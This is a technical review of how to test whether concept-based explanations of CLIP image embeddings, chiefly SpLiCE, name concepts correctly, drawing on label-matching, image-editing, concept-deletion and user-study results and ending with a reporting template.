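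Zhou and Gerych provide the most direct test of SpLiCE's names. They took the 174 concepts shared by their THINGS list and a SpLiCE vocabulary of 10,000 LAION words, and checked whether each word's weight predicted which of 3,982 pictures had that property. SpLiCE's average AUC was 0.536, barely above chance. On average, a word had zero weight in 92.7% of the pictures where it applied, and 41 of the 174 words had zero weight in all of them.

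| Picture | Correct word with zero weight | Some of the words SpLiCE used |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | "animal" | "tiger", "snowy", "wildlife" |
| Strawberry | "fruit" | "strawberry", "produce" |
| Stereo | "electronic" | "stereo", "radio", "cassette" |
| Tortilla | "edible" | "tortilla", "recipe", "pancakes" |

Nearly all of SpLiCE's errors on these words must come from leaving out a word that fits the picture, so these figures are less damning than they look. If a word is used for 7.3% of the pictures it fits and for no others, its AUC is 0.5 + 0.073/2, or about 0.537, which is almost the same as the measured value.

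If an explanation lists "tiger" but not "animal", someone looking at that one picture can infer the missing word. But someone counting animals across a dataset by adding up the weights on "animal" would miss most of them. A fair test should report one score for exact words and another that also accepts more specific words, with WordNet or people deciding which ones count.

Gemma 4 produced the labels from both the picture and the object's name, so some may reflect general information about tigers rather than what the picture shows. Zhou and Gerych's method had an AUC of 0.868, but it was trained on labels from the same model and used a newer encoder than SpLiCE did.

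Human labels also contain errors. When annotators for *SUB* (2025), a benchmark of artificial bird pictures, judged the attributes in the original CUB photographs, they agreed with the dataset's labels only 79.4% to 82.5% of the time. A method that scored 80% against those labels might therefore be about as good as a person. A tester should first have people relabel a sample to show readers what score to expect from a perfect method.

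### Changing one thing in the picture

Concept scores can match labels because certain things usually occur together. If beach pictures often include umbrellas, a method could return "umbrella" after recognising only the beach. Removing the umbrella and decomposing the edited picture would reveal this, because the method would still return "umbrella".

*SUB* does something similar with birds. Its pictures show species with one attribute replaced by one they don't normally have. Annotators recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The best concept bottleneck model scored 45.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although the tested models scored up to 96.7% on ordinary CUB pictures. The models had apparently learned which attributes go with which species. Nobody has published a SpLiCE result on this benchmark, but testing it would need no training.

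For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or to remove one kind of object from an MS-COCO scene. They then checked the results and discarded failed edits.

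Their score adds up how the relevant units respond. A unit or group of units counts as +1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attribute that the edit added and Δ_rem for the one it removed, and the score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose that in 100 pairs "spotted" switches on 40 times and off 5 times, while "solid" switches off 30 times and on 5 times. Then Δ_add is 0.35, Δ_rem is −0.25 and the score is 0.60, out of a maximum of 2.

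Klotz and colleagues had to work out which units of each sparse autoencoder matched each human label. SpLiCE's atoms already have names, so a tester could count "spotted" and its near-synonyms directly. If a word stays on an image's concept list after its object disappears from the image, that would be good evidence that context produced the word.

They also checked whether their scores could be used to distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations, and the matching and editing scores could. A popular measure of whether each unit responds to similar images hardly changed, and a measure of how well the units preserve the embedding's neighbourhoods was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Testers should run this check on any new measure of correctness before relying on it.

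All the trained autoencoders matched the human labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings did. Larger dictionaries often improved the match but made the response to edits worse, so matching labels is not a sufficient test alone.

A test can also check where in an image a concept scores highest. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* did this with pictures of indigo buntings. The highest score for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 96.7% of the time, much more often than for the unrelated concept "a red face". This result covers only one concept for one species, and a concept that simply responded to birds could also pass.

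### What happens when someone deletes a concept

If a concept is named correctly, deleting it should affect predictions about what it names but not other predictions. In the CelebA experiment, deleting "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered zero-shot accuracy from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender.

A picture with no weight on either word keeps its prediction, so the drop means that at least 19% of the test pictures had weight on one or both words. If only one person in fifteen wore glasses, SpLiCE would have given the words to many people without glasses. More probably, glasses were more common than that in the test set, but the paper doesn't report how common.

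Gender is also an easy comparison, because glasses are only loosely related to it. Deleting "lipstick" and measuring gender would be a harder test, because the encoder may infer one from the other. A tester should choose some closely related pairs in advance, and should also delete random words with the same total weight to measure how much damage any deletion does.

In the Waterbirds experiment, deleting land words raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.60. The researchers had trained the classifier they edited, so this result doesn't show that CLIP's zero-shot predictions rely on the background to the same extent. The published table omits both groups on water, so readers can't check whether landbirds there lost accuracy. Errors may have remained because the weights contained too little information about the birds, and not only because other words still described the land.

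Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of weight. Accuracy on birds collapsed quickly when they started with the largest weights and declined slowly when they started with the smallest. The weights therefore reflect how much each concept contributes to the prediction. They are not evidence that the concepts' names are accurate, because a decomposition into random vectors would probably show the same pattern.

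They also added true attributes from the bird annotations to the list and recomputed the weights, and accuracy rose. Extra vectors of any kind help to rebuild an embedding, so the attributes' meanings may or may not have contributed to the rise. Repeating the test with the same number of false attributes would separate the two effects.

In an example from *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, deleting one concept made SpLiCE rate two similar videos as much less alike, while GRACE's rating hardly changed. The paper counts this stability in GRACE's favour. Stability is useful if the deleted concept was wrong, but if the concept was correct and important, stability suggests that the explanation has little to do with the output. The tester should therefore decide in advance which deletions should change the result.

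### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture and a set of concepts, marked which concepts were present, and then guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the model's choice | Median time per picture |
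|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

People took longer with explanations that had more concepts and were no better at predicting the model. Even the advantage of concepts over example pictures was small compared with the differences between participants. When the researchers described the trade-off between brevity and accuracy, 82% of people preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64.

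Participants had to judge whether each concept was present, whereas SpLiCE lists only concepts it has already selected. Reading such a list is probably easier, so 32 is a reasonable ceiling but not an exact one. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept more detail.

A test should use the same list length for accuracy and for human judgments. SpLiCE's user study showed participants only the top six concepts, but some of the paper's accuracies come from lists of 20 to 35. Those accuracies therefore depend partly on words that no participant rated.

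### Are the concepts easier to detect than the classes?

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because it contains a toilet" assumes that the model can recognise the toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from ResNet18 features and comparing them with classifiers for the scenes and species that such concepts usually explain. They scored both sets by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above false ones, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable.

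| Labels | Median score |
|---|---|
| Concepts used to explain scenes | 7.6% |
| Scene classes | 37.5% |
| Concepts used to explain birds | 2.3% |
| Bird classes | 65.9% |

The bathroom class scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five leading concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes the researchers examined, at least one leading concept was harder to learn than the scene itself.

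The model may therefore recognise a bathroom from its overall appearance, and "toilet" may be on the list because toilets and bathrooms occur together. But a low score can have other causes. A small object may barely affect features that summarise the whole picture, some concepts had poor labels or few examples, and the classes and concepts came from different datasets.

The same problem can affect SpLiCE, even though it doesn't learn its atoms from labelled pictures. A tester could train one classifier for "toilet" and one for "bathroom" on the original CLIP embeddings, using the same pictures and equal numbers of examples. If the toilet classifier does badly, "toilet" should not count as a reason for the prediction without further evidence, such as a test on a picture with the toilet edited out. If it does well, the embeddings contain information about the toilet, but CLIP may not use it.

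### One page of results

The table below is a template for reporting such a test, filled in with published results for SpLiCE. "Graph only" means a paper plotted the result without giving a number, and "empty" means there seems to be no published result. CLIP's score is in brackets.

The CelebA figures come from Bhalla and colleagues. The ImageNet and MS-COCO scores come from the rerun in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, and the CUB score comes from *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. The THINGS row uses Zhou and Gerych's results. The random controls are random vectors because nobody has published the stricter test of putting irrelevant words in SpLiCE's dictionary.

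| Dataset | Class names in vocabulary | Concepts per image | Score with full vocabulary | Score without class names | Random control | Concept correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Empty | Several lengths | Graph only | Empty | Graph only | Empty |
| MIT States | Empty | Several lengths | Graph only | Empty | Graph only | Empty |
| CelebA, glasses | At least one | 5–20 | 0.88 (0.91) | Empty; 0.69 after deleting two words from finished lists | Empty | Empty |
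| CelebA, gender | Empty | 5–20 | 0.97 (0.98) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| MS-COCO, image to caption | Empty | Not given | 32.26% (51.90%) | Empty | Graph only | Distance from captions, graph only |
| ImageNet | Empty | Not given | 42.91% (61.92%) | Empty | Graph only | Ratings for 20 pictures |
| CUB | Empty | Not given | 0.070 (0.474) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| THINGS | Empty; 174 of 256 property names | 13.5 | Empty | Empty | Empty | AUC of 0.536 for exact words |
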